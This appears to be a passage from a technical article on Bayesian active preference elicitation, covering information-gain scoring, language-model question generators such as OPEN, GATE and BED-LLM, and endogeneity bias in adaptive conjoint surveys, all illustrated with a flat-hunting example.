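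Participants found questions with an explanation easier, and their average workload score fell from about 25 to 17 out of 100. But when they ranked the four combinations, the differences weren't significant, and one participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others. A related problem appeared in simulations with one neglected feature, where the explanations helped at first but performance later declined. The answers didn't indicate how to balance the neglected feature against the others, and because the robot limited the total size of the weights, the other weights shrank as the neglected feature's weight grew.

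Merker and colleagues didn't test what happens when the language model wrongly calls a feature irrelevant, but the formulas imply that the mistake would be hard or impossible to correct. Suppose the tenant's true weight for gardens is 1. In the numerical example, asking about a pair that differs only in the garden has an expected information gain of 0.07 bits, so the assistant will rarely ask about it. Even if it did, it would need ten such questions to raise its estimate to 0.5 on average, whereas a single question would raise the estimate for a neglected feature to 0.8. If the assistant also tells the tenant to focus on the commute, the response model removes gardens from every answer, so no number of answers can correct the mistake.

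The voting makes this mistake more likely for people with unusual preferences. Under its instructions, the language model judges what a typical person would consider necessary for the task, and calls a feature irrelevant if the case is unclear. The strength of the prior depends little on how close the vote was. Six votes out of ten for "irrelevant" give it 60% of the precision of a unanimous vote.

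### The question pool

The designer can generate the pool in advance, as Bıyık and colleagues did with 500,000 random pairs of movements, which made the search faster. Merker and colleagues built a set of movements for a robot carrying a knife through a kitchen with a stove and a cat. The knife pointed in many directions across this set, so there were plenty of comparisons about where it should point. Few movements stayed clear of both the cat and the stove, so few questions could teach the robot to balance the two.

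Restricting the pool to acceptable options also has a drawback. A real robot can't safely make arbitrary movements near people, but with a safety filter it would show only good behaviour. Merker and colleagues cite research in which reward models trained on such data gave too much reward to behaviour that people reject, so they showed their participants simulated movements.

A larger pool can also make the questions worse. In the example where the tenant rates one flat at a time, the assistant first asked about flat C, for an expected gain of 2.1 bits. If the pool also includes a €4,000 penthouse five minutes from work, the assistant asks about that first, although the tenant would never rent it, because under a linear model the expected gain is 4.8 bits. The rating is very useful if the value of money really is linear up to €4,000, but otherwise the assistant has learned about prices the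 tenant will never pay.

*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern in a classification task with a Gaussian process. Larger pools included more unusual cases. The learner chose these, and its predictions on ordinary cases got worse. With a pool of 100,000 cases, choosing by information gain was far worse than choosing at random.

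### What the information is about

The score so far measures information about the hypotheses. Bickford Smith and colleagues propose measuring information about future predictions instead, and call the result expected predictive information gain (EPIG). The designer specifies a target distribution, which is the mix of situations in which the learner will use what it has learned. The learner then scores a question by how much the answer would reduce its uncertainty about the answer to a random question $Q^*$ from this distribution:

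$$\text{EPIG}(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{Q^*}\Big[H(a^* \mid Q^*) - \sum_a P(a \mid Q)\,H(a^* \mid Q^*, a, Q)\Big]$$

Suppose a learner assigns equal probability to "price only", "commute only" and "garden only", and the tenant will only have to choose between cheap, distant flats and expensive, nearby ones, none with a garden. The three questions from the earlier table then score as follows.

| Question | Information about the hypotheses (bits) | Information about the tenant's future choices (bits) |
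|---|---|---|
| 1: price against commute | 0.354 | 0.136 |
| 2: price against garden | 0.354 | 0.033 |
| 3: garden or no garden | 0.125 | 0 |

The standard score ranks questions 1 and 2 equally. EPIG scores question 1 clearly higher, and gives question 3 zero because its answer wouldn't change the forecast for the flats the tenant will see.

The gap between the two scores can be arbitrarily large. Bickford Smith and colleagues give the example of a Gaussian process whose predictions matter only between 0 and 1. If the learner queries more and more points, spaced further and further apart, its information about the whole function grows without limit while its information about the relevant range shrinks to zero. In linear models the gap is usually smaller, because learning the weights improves predictions everywhere.

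In their experiments, EPIG matched or beat the standard score on every dataset. Its advantage was largest when the task was to tell handwritten ones from sevens but the pool contained all ten digits. It also did well when the real target distribution was unknown and the learner drew its targets from the pool instead. *Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning* (2024) reports that EPIG beat random selection in cases where the standard score did not. These experiments used classification tasks, so they show that the standard score can waste questions, but not how often it does so when people are interviewed about their preferences.

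Houlsby and colleagues' argument for the standard score still applies if the designer doesn't know how the model will be used. EPIG also takes more computation for comparisons, because the learner has to repeat the calculation for many target questions. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) points out that EPIG also doesn't account for how an answer would help set the model's hyperparameters, such as how quickly similarity fades in a Gaussian process.

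The target distribution is another assumption about the person. In the example, "garden only" has a probability of one third, but the assistant will never ask question 3. If gardens later come within the tenant's budget, the assistant will have learned little about how much they matter to the tenant.

### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of questions, such as the ten per task in the coffee study. The alternative is to stop once no question's expected information gain exceeds its penalty. Bıyık and colleagues set the penalty by simulating 100 users and checking when the estimated weights stopped getting much closer to the true ones. The simulated users answered according to the response model, so the penalty may not suit real people who answer differently. Several participants in one of their user studies also complained about waiting, because the robot took about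 45 seconds to generate each question.

Bıyık and colleagues prove that this stopping rule is optimal, but only for questions fixed in advance. A learner that adapts can sometimes gain from continuing, because the first answer may reveal a follow-up question worth more than any question was at the start. In their 2019 paper, Bıyık and colleagues guarantee that choosing one question at a time comes close to the best sequence, but this guarantee has a similar gap. They say in their later paper that information gain provides no such guarantee.

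The stopping point also depends on which hypotheses the designer included. Suppose learner A, which considers only price and commute, has a penalty of 0.1 bits per question. Asking question 1 is worth 0.53 bits the first time and 0.21 the second. If the two answers agree, asking a third time is worth only 0.03 bits, which is less than the penalty, so the learner stops, 99% sure of its conclusion. A tenant who cares only about gardens would answer question 1 at random, so there is a 50% chance that the first two answers agree and the interview ends there.

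## When a language model supplies the hypotheses and the questions

Learner A fails the tenant who cares only about gardens because its designer never listed gardens. A language model asked what people look for in a flat would probably mention gardens, along with noise, lifts, pets and damp. The designer could let the model supply the list of features to consider, and perhaps also let it ask the questions, using ordinary sentences instead of presenting pairs of flats.

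Whether this frees the learner from a fixed hypothesis space depends on how much the model takes over. In OPEN, a system from 2024, the model lists the features and a Bayesian learner chooses the comparisons. In GATE, the model writes each question and the system calculates no score. In BED-LLM, the model proposes hypotheses, such as descriptions of possible users, along with candidate questions, and the system uses the EIG score to choose which question to ask.

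### A list of features from the model

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) describes OPEN, a system that recommends news articles. OPEN gives GPT-4 a description of this task, and GPT-4 returns ten features in order of importance, such as whether an article discusses science. OPEN then works much like the flat assistant, using a weighted sum of features, the Bradley-Terry curve and a sample of possible weights. Each question compares two options, and each option has two of the ten features, so there are 990 possible comparisons. OPEN picks the comparison with the highest EIG, and GPT-4 turns it into a sentence with two invented articles as examples.

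GPT-4's ranking also sets the prior. Every weight starts centred on zero, with a spread proportional to 1.2 − 0.12*i* for the feature in place *i*. The prior is wider for highly ranked features, so questions about them tend to score higher. If *i* starts at one, the tenth feature has a spread of zero, and the learner will keep its weight at zero whatever the person answers. If *i* starts at zero, the last feature has a tenth of the first one's spread.

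The list of features stays the same throughout the interview. A reader who chooses articles by length is in the same position as the garden tenant, unless GPT-4 included length in its ten features. Handa and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that a future version could add features that better explain the answers.

Handa and colleagues tested OPEN with about 40 people in each setting. Participants answered questions for five minutes and then chose one article from each of 15 pairs of real *New York Times* articles. When the features and prediction method were the same, comparisons chosen by EIG worked better than comparisons GPT-4 wrote without a score. However, when GPT-4 made the predictions, open-ended questions did far better than either kind of comparison. OPEN did best overall because its Bayesian model predicted choices from the comparisons better than GPT-4 did. That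 model can't use free text, so they couldn't combine it with the open-ended questions.

### Asking without a score

GATE, the method in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), relies on free text. GPT-4 is given the transcript so far and told to write the most informative next question. GATE doesn't calculate how informative a question is or keep a list of hypotheses. After the interview, GPT-4 reads the whole transcript and predicts the person's choices.

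This does remove one barrier, the need to list the relevant features beforehand. Suppose GPT-4 generates a question about what a good evening at home looks like, and the tenant replies that they can't stand traffic noise. GPT-4 can use that reply to predict which flats the tenant will like, even if nobody had listed noise as a feature.

The designer still makes assumptions, but they are now in the prompt. For news articles, Li and colleagues told GPT-4 to go for breadth rather than depth and never to treat an answer as complete. In early trials, people conversed freely with the model, but it sometimes repeated itself or followed the latest reply so closely that it lost track of the task. The researchers therefore tested three restricted formats: open-ended questions, yes-or-no questions, and invented examples for the person to judge.

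The experiments involved 388 people and three tasks. Participants first spent up to five minutes answering GPT-4's questions, labelling existing articles, or writing their own description of what they wanted. They then said which of 16 articles they would read, in which of 28 situations it would be acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which of 54 strings looked like valid email addresses. The researchers measured how much probability GPT-4 assigned to each person's actual choices, with extra credit for reaching a high probability quickly.

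Open-ended questions did significantly better than the alternatives for articles and email addresses, and about as well as people's own descriptions for the moral question. But for email addresses, only one of the three formats, the invented examples, did significantly better than GPT-4 with no answers at all, which weakens the email result. Each combination of method and task had only about 20 to 30 participants, all English speakers from the United States. None of the alternatives used EIG, so the experiment doesn't show whether calculating it would have helped.

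Li and colleagues also checked whether talking to GPT-4 had changed what people wanted. For each test item, they compared the share of "yes" answers from people who had answered GPT-4's questions with the share from people who had only written a description. The shares were similar, which makes a large shift in one direction unlikely, but this comparison could miss changes in different people that cancel out.

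A model may not use what people tell it in free text. One participant who answered open-ended questions in the OPEN study complained that the chatbot ignored much of their input, "as though it had its own 'agenda'". Another said it kept asking the same question. Handa and colleagues found both problems in the transcripts.

### Sampled descriptions as hypotheses

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) again uses explicit hypotheses and the score. Each hypothesis is a piece of text. In 20 Questions, it is the name of an animal, a celebrity or a thing. For film recommendations, it is a paragraph about someone's taste. In a flat-hunting version, it might be "a couple with a dog who would accept a long commute for a garden". Each round has six steps.

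1. The language model writes a batch of hypotheses, with instructions to make them varied. The target is 15 in 20 Questions and five for films.
2. For each hypothesis, the model estimates how likely each of the person's earlier answers would have been. If any answer gets a probability below 0.2, the program rejects the hypothesis. Hypotheses from the previous round stay if they fit the latest answer.
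3. The program removes duplicates and gives every remaining hypothesis the same probability.
4. The model proposes questions with a fixed set of possible answers, 15 in 20 Questions and eight for films.
5. For each question, the model estimates how likely each answer would be under each hypothesis, and the program calculates the EIG from these estimates.
6. The program asks the question with the highest score and adds the answer to the history.

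The language model provides the hypotheses, the response model and the question pool, while the designer provides the instructions, the threshold and the equal probabilities.

The threshold makes the system's update different from the one used to calculate the score. If the tenant picks the cheap flat in learner A's first question, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of "commute only" to 10%. A threshold of 0.2 removes this hypothesis altogether, because the answer had a probability of only 0.1 under it, and the program would reject it again if the language model suggested it again. With the 90% reliability used earlier, a tenant answering ten such questions has a 65% chance of making at least one mistake, which is enough to rule out the correct description permanently. Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that their update is only partly Bayesian, and argue that a full Bayesian update would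 take too many calls to the language model.

The score also depends on whether the designer asks the model for a hypothesis or an answer first. EIG can be calculated over hypotheses or over answers, and the two results agree only if both calculations use the same joint probabilities. With a language model they may not, because asking for a tenant and then that tenant's answer can produce different combinations from asking for an answer and then a tenant who would give it. BED-LLM starts with the hypothesis because a model's probabilities for a few short answers are easier to calculate and more meaningful than its probabilities for whole paragraphs.

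### Why the model's own prior needs correcting

The simplest prior would give each hypothesis the probability the language model assigns to it. Choudhury and colleagues found that this prior is typically heavily overconfident in a few hypotheses, even with careful prompts and settings that make the output more random. To illustrate this, they drew 200 names from a model after two questions in a celebrity guessing game. Most of the probability fell on a few famous people, including Vincent van Gogh, although many others fitted the answers.

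The model also made suggestions that contradicted earlier answers. In one game, after the answers had established that the person was male and associated with civil rights or social justice, GPT-4o-mini's next 15 suggestions included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. The filter catches such contradictions, and the varied batch and equal probabilities address the overconfidence.

The experiments show how much these corrections matter. Six language models each played 20 Questions with three sets of 100 targets, giving 18 combinations of model and set. The averages below come from the results Choudhury and colleagues list for each combination.

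| Hypotheses | How the system chooses a question | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None written out | The model asks directly | 30% |
| None written out | The model reasons in writing, then asks | 40% |
| Samples without corrections | EIG | 27% |
| Corrected samples | The model picks one of the proposed questions | 39% |
| Corrected samples | Entropy of the forecast alone | 58% |
| Corrected samples | EIG | 71% |

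With uncorrected hypotheses, EIG did slightly worse than using no score. Some of that loss probably comes from the final guess, which relies on the same hypotheses. Correcting them adds 44 percentage points, whereas replacing the entropy score with full EIG adds 13. The most important decision in building such a system is therefore how to produce and maintain the hypotheses.

Choudhury and colleagues report an average gain of 37.4 percentage points over direct prompting. The average across the 18 combinations in the table is slightly higher, about 40 points. The gain was 50 points for animals and 46 for celebrities but only 25 for things, a set that ranges from clothing to mythical creatures. Fifteen samples may cover less of such a broad category. The models were GPT-4o and others of its generation, so newer ones may need less correction.

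### Questions tied to the samples

In 20 Questions, the program shows the model its current hypotheses and asks for questions that would split them into roughly equal groups. This works well when the hypotheses are distinct names, but it lets the sampled hypotheses influence both which questions the model proposes and how the program scores them. Choudhury and colleagues warn that the questions can become too closely fitted to the samples. For films, where descriptions overlap, they had the model propose questions from the history of answers alone, although the samples still determined the scores.

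Suppose the flat assistant has five descriptions of tenants, none of which mentions noise. A question about a quiet street may still score above zero, unlike learner A's question about gardens, because the language model can infer an answer from the rest of each description. It might give three descriptions of families a 90% chance of choosing the quiet street and two descriptions of students a 50% chance. The question then scores 0.15 bits. But under Bayes' rule, the answer "quiet" would raise the combined probability of the families from 60% to 73%, which also gives more weight to everything else in their descriptions. If the families also want gardens, the assistant will raise its estimate that the tenant wants one, even if the tenant chose the quiet street only because they sleep badly.

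If the model predicts that the people in all five descriptions are equally likely to choose the quiet street, the question scores zero, even if the model proposed it. More samples don't necessarily help. In one celebrity game, five candidate questions ranked in the same order with ten samples as with 85. This match suggests that a small sample represents the model's output fairly well, but it can't show whether the model would ever write a description that fits an unusual person.

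### Simulated users and real people

All the BED-LLM results come from simulations in which a second language model plays the user. This model receives the target and one question at a time, without the questioner's hypotheses or the earlier conversation. Choudhury and colleagues used the same model in both roles in some games and different models in others, and BED-LLM kept its advantage when the models differed.

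The film experiment started from the ratings of 200 real users in MovieLens, a public dataset. A language model summarised each user's ratings in a paragraph, and the simulated user used the paragraph to answer five multiple-choice questions, each with a "none of the above" option. After each answer, the questioner recommended ten films, and the simulated user rated how well they suited the paragraph on a scale from 1 to 5. BED-LLM's recommendations received higher ratings than those from direct prompting, though direct prompting was more competitive than in 20 Questions. The advantage was clearest when the questioner and the simulated user were models from different families. Choosing questions by entropy alone gave no improvement over direct prompting.

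The runs with different models are a useful test of whether BED-LLM can cope when answers don't follow its own response model. They are a weaker test of its hypotheses, because the true taste, like the hypotheses, was always a paragraph written by a language model, and models trained on similar text probably describe film tastes in similar ways. A real person may care about something such a paragraph would leave out, or change their mind while answering.

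The evidence from people therefore concerns OPEN and GATE. It supports using open-ended questions to collect information and EIG to choose comparisons, but not BED-LLM's combination of sampled descriptions and EIG.

### Training the questioner

A designer can also train a model to ask good questions instead of calculating a score during the interview. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) did this for film recommendations in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*. They started with profiles that a language model had written from MovieLens ratings. A larger model sorted each profile's contents from general to specific and wrote questions that would reveal them. The researchers then removed the answers one at a time, most specific first, until the profile was empty. A smaller model learned from these partial profiles which question to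 ask next. It starts with broad topics such as genre and moves on to details such as directors.

They report that training helped the model recover the profiles, again with a simulated user, which answers "I don't know" when the profile doesn't cover the subject. A question about something the profile's author left out therefore can never reveal a preference in this test, however much it would matter to a real viewer. Here, the training profiles take the place of the designer's list of features.

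Other groups train for different goals. Choudhury and colleagues mention Wu and colleagues (2025), who use reinforcement learning to reward a model for output that quickly leads to the right answer. The reward and the users the model practices with during training then shape its questions, and the finished program may contain nothing like a prior that an auditor could read.

### Each model's own leanings

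Even without special training, models differ in what they rate as worth finding out. De Lima and Yang (2026) measured this in 11 openly available models in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*. They paired each of 142 short arguments on controversial topics with 71 possible goals for an interview. For every pair, they recorded each model's probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the argument was worth pursuing for that goal.

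Agreement between models was modest, with most correlations between 0.2 and 0.6. All 11 models gave a high rating to the argument that a multi-party system makes majorities harder to reach when the interview was about multi-party systems. When the interview was about opposing collectivism, three models gave the same argument scores of 0.97 or more, while the three Qwen models gave it almost zero.

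These differences add up over an interview. In a simulation, De Lima and Yang had each model repeatedly choose one of seven possible views to ask about, and a coin toss decided whether the respondent held that view. After 100 choices, Phi-4-mini had covered 23 topics on average and Qwen2.5-14B had covered 45, compared with 33 for random choice. The models never wrote questions and no real person answered, so the simulation measures only how differently the models choose what to ask about. The study is most relevant to systems like GATE, where the model alone decides what to ask. BED-LLM's score limits the model's influence over which question is chosen, but the model still proposes the candidates.

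A single instruction can also change these priorities. When the prompt said that repeated information was less valuable, Qwen2.5-14B's average score for views very similar to ones already confirmed was 0.26 when it could see the history and 0.82 when it couldn't. With a neutral prompt, the two scores were almost the same, 0.89 and 0.90. De Lima and Yang conclude that showing a model the earlier answers doesn't reliably stop it from seeking the same information again.

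### A wider prior that is harder to inspect

A language model can supply far more possible preferences than a designer would list by hand, but it tends to fill in missing information with what most people want. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) analyses this tendency with a simple mathematical model of two groups with opposite tastes.

Suppose flats differ in ten yes-or-no features, and two groups of tenants usually have opposite tastes on every feature. The majority group contains 80% of tenants, and each tenant has a 10% chance of departing from their group's usual taste on any given feature. An assistant that asks nothing gives everyone the majority's ideal flat, which on average has one wrong feature for a majority tenant and nine for a minority tenant. If the assistant first asks about one feature and uses the answer to guess the tenant's group, it gets an average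 of 1.6 of the other nine features wrong for tenants in either group.

The question spares the minority tenant more than seven errors but leaves the majority tenant worse off by 0.6. Park and colleagues treat answering a question as equivalent to one wrong feature. By that measure, asking leaves the average tenant very slightly worse off, so an assistant that maximises the average would ask nothing. Their model also assumes that the assistant knows exactly how common each preference is. If the assistant's prior is overconfident, as Choudhury and colleagues found, it may give minority tastes less weight than their real share.

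An auditor can read learner A's list of hypotheses and see that gardens are missing. OPEN's ten features are just as easy to read. With BED-LLM, the auditor can read the samples from each round, but these change from one interview to the next and don't show which hypotheses the model would never generate. With GATE, the auditor has only the prompt and the transcript. A transcript that never mentions noise doesn't show whether the model considered noise and judged it unimportant or would never have asked about it. Replacing the language model can change which preferences the system considers, even if the prompt stays the same.

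## Whether choosing questions this way steers the result when the hypotheses are right

Calling a preference learner directive may mean that it sets the agenda by deciding what the interview is about, that it biases the record by picking questions that push its conclusions in one direction, or that it changes the person. For instance, a tenant who answers ten questions about commuting may start to care more about commuting. Each of these effects can happen without the others. Learner A, the assistant that considers only price and commute, controls the agenda completely, but it may still accurately describe a tenant who cares only about those two things.

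Suppose for now that the tenant's true preferences are among the learner's hypotheses and that the response model describes their answers correctly.

### No question shifts the record on average

Before asking question $Q$, the learner can work out what probability it would give hypothesis $h$ after each possible answer. The average of these probabilities, weighted by the learner's own forecast of the answers, is

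$$\sum_a P(a \mid Q)\,P(h \mid a, Q) = \sum_a P(a \mid Q)\,\frac{P(a \mid Q, h)\,P(h)}{P(a \mid Q)} = P(h)\sum_a P(a \mid Q, h) = P(h)$$

The first step uses Bayes' rule. The forecast then cancels, and the probabilities of the possible answers under $h$ add up to one, so the expected posterior equals the prior. The derivation doesn't depend on how $Q$ was chosen, so the result holds for the question with the highest expected information gain, a random question, or one picked by a designer who wants a particular outcome.

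For example, Learner A's question 1 raises the probability of "price only" from 0.5 to 0.9 if the tenant picks the cheap flat and lowers it to 0.1 if they pick the near one. A tenant who cares only about price picks the cheap flat 90% of the time, so for this tenant the probability after the question averages 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

| Question | "Price only" if the tenant picks the first flat | If they pick the second | Average for a price tenant | Average for a commute tenant | Average of the two |
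|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: price against commute | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| 2: price against garden | 0.643 | 0.167 | 0.595 | 0.405 | 0.5 |
| 3: garden or no garden | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The forum post *Conservation of Expected Evidence* names the rule and gives an example of people breaking it. Spee, a confessor to accused witches, saw that accusers took it as proof of guilt if a woman fled, and also if she stayed, because they said the devil had held her back. An assistant that raised the probability of "price only" after either answer would make the same mistake.

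An auditor can test a real system for this, and some update rules fail. BED-LLM's rule, for example, drops any hypothesis that gave the tenant's answer a probability below 0.2 and treats the rest as equally likely. Suppose learner A used this rule after question 2. If the tenant picked the cheap flat, both hypotheses would survive and "price only" would stay at 0.5. If they picked the flat with the garden, "price only" would drop to zero, because it gave that answer a probability of only 0.1. Asking the question would therefore lower the probability of "price only" from 0.5 to an average of 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.35. Even for tenants who do care only about price, the average would fall to 0.45.

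With Bayes' rule, the guarantee covers whole interviews as well as single questions. Each round leaves the average unchanged, so any number of rounds does too, even when the learner picks each question in light of the earlier answers. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The property also limits what a designer can achieve by choosing when to stop. Suppose the designer wants learner A to conclude "price only" and has it repeat question 1 until that hypothesis passes 95%. This happens once the tenant has chosen the cheap flat two more times than the near one. Every price tenant eventually reaches that point, but only one commute tenant in 81 ever does. For the other commute tenants, the interview continues and the probability of "price only" falls towards zero.

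The true hypothesis also tends to gain. If the tenant answers as $h$ predicts, the average probability of $h$ after the question is

$$P(h)\sum_a \frac{P(a \mid Q, h)^2}{P(a \mid Q)}$$

The sum is at least one, and it equals one only if $h$ predicts the same chances as the overall forecast. So when the hypotheses and the response model are right, no question on average moves the learner away from the truth.

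### What the average leaves open

The choice of question matters a good deal for an individual tenant. The learner gives a price tenant's true type an average probability of 0.82 after question 1 but only 0.595 after question 2. One price tenant in ten picks the near flat in question 1 by mistake, which lowers that probability to 0.1. The guarantee doesn't help that tenant, although further questions will probably correct the error.

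The choice of question can also determine what the assistant does. Suppose the assistant gives "price only", "commute only" and "garden only" a probability of one third each, asks one question, and then recommends flats for the most probable kind of tenant. Questions 1 and 2 have the same expected information gain. If it asks question 2, "price only" or "garden only" rises to 60% and "commute only" stays at 33% whatever the tenant answers, so it can't recommend flats for a commute tenant. If it asks question 1, it identifies a commute tenant 90% of the time but can never identify a garden tenant. The average probability of each hypothesis is one third after either question. The guarantee covers those averages, but not a decision that depends on which hypothesis is most probable.

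Until enough answers come in, the designer's prior also has more influence on the record than the tenant's answers do. Suppose learner A starts with 90% for "price only" and interviews a commute tenant. The average probability of "price only" is still 55% after one round of question 1, then falls to 25% after two rounds and 16% after three.

Finally, the average runs over the learner's own forecast, which Houlsby and colleagues also use in the score, and the real mix of tenants may be different. If 80% of them are commute tenants but the prior is still 50-50, the average probability of "price only" is 31% after question 1, 44% after question 2 and 50% after question 3. A letting agency that averaged these records to find out what its customers want would get a different result depending on the question, and none would match the true share of 20%. Question 1 comes closest because an informative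 question reduces the error from a wrong prior. Question 3 is uninformative, so it leaves the prior in place.

### The dispute over adaptive questions in market research

Market researchers have argued over a similar problem for ratings. In conjoint analysis, they ask people to evaluate products described by their features, then use the answers to estimate how much each feature is worth (its partworth). One widely used version, Adaptive Conjoint Analysis (ACA), shows two products and asks how strongly the person prefers one to the other. It selects pairs that the person's earlier answers suggest are nearly equal in value. This criterion, called utility balance, differs from information gain, but it also makes each question depend on previous answers.

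Hauser and Toubia (2005) showed in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* that choosing each question based on earlier answers can bias the estimates. This problem, called endogeneity, arises because a person's answers contain errors, which then affect the choice of the next question.

A simplified case with two features shows the mechanism. Suppose parking is worth €60 a month to a tenant and a balcony is worth €40. The assistant first asks how much more parking is worth than a balcony. The true difference is €20, but the answer is equally likely to be €30 too high or €30 too low. The assistant then asks for the value of whichever feature now looks less valuable, because that comparison seems closest to balanced. It works out the other feature's value from the two answers. Errors in the second answer average out to zero.

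| First answer | Next question | Average estimate for parking | Average estimate for the balcony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking worth €50 more | Balcony | €90 | €40 |
| Parking worth €10 less | Parking | €60 | €70 |
| Average of both cases | | €75 | €55 |

Both estimates are €15 too high, which is 25% for parking and 38% for the balcony. If the assistant had asked about the balcony second whatever the first answer was, both estimates would have been right on average. Hauser and Toubia prove that in this two-feature case the bias is always upwards and proportionally larger for the less valuable feature. They compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize. ACA picks the pair that looks most balanced, and some pairs look balanced only because of earlier errors. For those pairs, the person's preference between the two products turns out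 stronger than predicted, and the estimates go up.

They also simulated 1,000 people with identical preferences over ten features, each answering 20 questions. The estimates were about 18% too high for the two least important features and 11 to 13% too high for the rest. Two further simulations support their explanation. When they chose questions without regard to balance, the bias almost disappeared. It also became insignificant when they kept the questions ACA had chosen but drew new errors for the answers, so that the errors were unrelated to the choice of questions.

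The evidence from real people is weaker. Hauser and Toubia compared 80 people who had answered ACA's questions about a laptop bag with 88 who had answered a fixed set. The estimated partworths were 42% larger on average with ACA, but the two groups were different people, and the relation between a feature's importance and its bias wasn't statistically significant. Hauser and Toubia consider the bias modest, about as large as the random error in people's answers, but it would matter for close decisions. In their simulated example, a feature worth $150 to customers is estimated at $142, so a manufacturer who could add it for $145 would wrongly leave it out.

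Pooling answers from many people can push the estimates the other way. Suppose tenants have different preferences and answer without error. The assistant asks directly about parking only if a tenant seems to value it less than a balcony, so the direct answers about parking come from the tenants who care least about it. When Hauser and Toubia simulated people with varied tastes and fitted a single model to all their answers, the average partworths were 41% too low.

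Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, replied that a Bayesian analyst can ignore the problem once the answers are in. They relied on the likelihood principle, which holds that everything the data can teach about a person's preferences is in the likelihood, the probability of the data under each hypothesis. For two rounds, the likelihood is

$$P(a_1, Q_2, a_2 \mid Q_1, h) = P(a_1 \mid Q_1, h)\;P(Q_2 \mid Q_1, a_1)\;P(a_2 \mid Q_2, h)$$

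The middle factor is the probability that the learner asks $Q_2$ next. It depends on the first answer, but once that answer is known, it is the same for every hypothesis $h$, because the learner has no other access to the person's preferences. It therefore cancels in Bayes' rule. An assistant that chose its questions along the way would reach the same posterior as one that asked the same questions from a fixed list and got the same answers.

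They didn't deny the bias, and they reproduced it themselves in a shorter version of their argument, published in the conference proceedings of the company that sells ACA (Sawtooth Software, 2008). They simulated people who each rated two features and then either the sum or the difference of the two, whichever seemed closer to zero. The true partworths were 1 and 2, but the estimates averaged 1.2 and 2.4.

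Hauser and Toubia keep the person fixed and average over the errors that this person might make, whereas a Bayesian keeps the answers fixed and averages over the people who might have given them. Suppose a tenant says that parking is worth €50 more than a balcony and that a balcony is worth €40. If each answer is off by €30 up or down, the tenant's true value for parking could be €30, €90 (in two different ways) or €150. If all of these were equally likely beforehand, the average is €90, which is the right estimate given what the assistant knows. Tenants who value parking at €60 will still get an estimate that is too high on average. If the designer knows that few tenants would pay €150, the prior should include this, which will lower the estimate.

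The same gap appears in learner A's record. A price tenant averages 0.82 instead of 1, so for that tenant the record is biased in Hauser and Toubia's sense. The commute tenant's average of 0.18 offsets this bias only if both kinds of tenant are as common as the prior assumes. A designer comparing methods before the interview therefore has good reason to simulate particular people, as Hauser and Toubia did. Once the interview is over, Liu and colleagues' argument applies, so the learner doesn't need to correct for how it chose the questions.

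Whether this bias can arise with expected information gain depends on the type of answer. With ratings and Bayesian linear regression, it can't, because the answers don't affect which questions the learner asks. It could arise with comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model, where the answers do affect later questions. Hauser and Toubia tested one adaptive method for comparisons, which narrows down the set of possible partworths, and found that its bias didn't differ significantly from that of a fixed set of questions. That method doesn't use information gain either, so the result is encouraging but indirect.

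### The learner has to keep all the answers

Liu and colleagues' argument holds only if the analysis includes every answer that influenced the choice of questions. If the first answer is missing, the middle factor no longer cancels. The assistant's choice of $Q_2$ is then evidence about the missing answer, and so about the tenant, but the analysis ignores that evidence.

Danaf, Guevara and colleagues (2020), in *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts*, extended the argument from ratings to choices and measured what happens when earlier answers are left out of the estimation. They simulated 10,000 people choosing between monthly transport plans over 16 rounds. The first two rounds offered random plans. From the third round on, a recommender used each person's earlier choices to offer the plans it predicted they would like best. The simulated people valued access to public transport at $100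 a month on average. The estimate was $96 when it used the first three rounds, but $191 when it used only the third. The people who saw plans with public transport in that round were mostly those who had already shown that they liked it, but the model treated the plans as if they had been offered at random.

The error shrank with more rounds. After 14 rounds without the first two, the estimate for public transport was back at $100, although the estimated appeal of having any plan at all was still somewhat off. Danaf and colleagues warn that they can't prove the bias always shrinks this way.

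Their examples show how easily a designer can break the condition. A designer might use a screening question to decide which options a survey shows, then leave the answer out of the model. Or an analyst might fit separate models to questions about city trips and suburban trips, even though the answers to one set helped determine the other set's questions. A flat assistant also breaks the condition if it uses a tenant's browsing history to pick questions but updates only on the tenant's answers. So does one that deletes old answers to save computing time, unless it has already included them in the posterior it carries forward. Bıyık's robots meet the condition because the demonstrations that shape their first questions are also part of the prior.

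### Every method sets an agenda

A ten-question interview leaves out most of what it could have covered, whether the questions are chosen by expected information gain, fixed in advance by a questionnaire's author, or drawn at random from a pool that someone assembled. Any method therefore steers the conversation in the weak sense of limiting what it covers, but methods may differ in how much they steer it and in what way.

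Suppose the pool contains only the three questions from the table and the interview has nine rounds.

| Method | Questions that involve a garden | What decides this |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list, each question three times | 6 | The author of the list |
| Random draws | 6 on average | The make-up of the pool |
| Learner A | 0 | The hypotheses "price only" and "commute only" |
| Learner B | 9 | The hypotheses "price only" and "garden only" |

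Learner A always asks question 1 and Learner B always asks question 2, because that is the question that scores highest for each learner, whatever the tenant has answered so far. Both interviews reflect the designer's hypotheses.

Random questions instead reflect the pool they are drawn from, which can be just as lopsided. If the assistant draws pairs from a market of 200 flats and only ten have gardens, a garden will distinguish the two flats in fewer than one pair in ten. The flats on offer then determine how often the questions test a preference for gardens, though nobody intended this. Fixed questionnaires can also contain assumptions about preferences. Danaf and colleagues note that efficient designs, which choose a survey's questions to estimate preferences precisely, rely heavily on prior estimates of those preferences.

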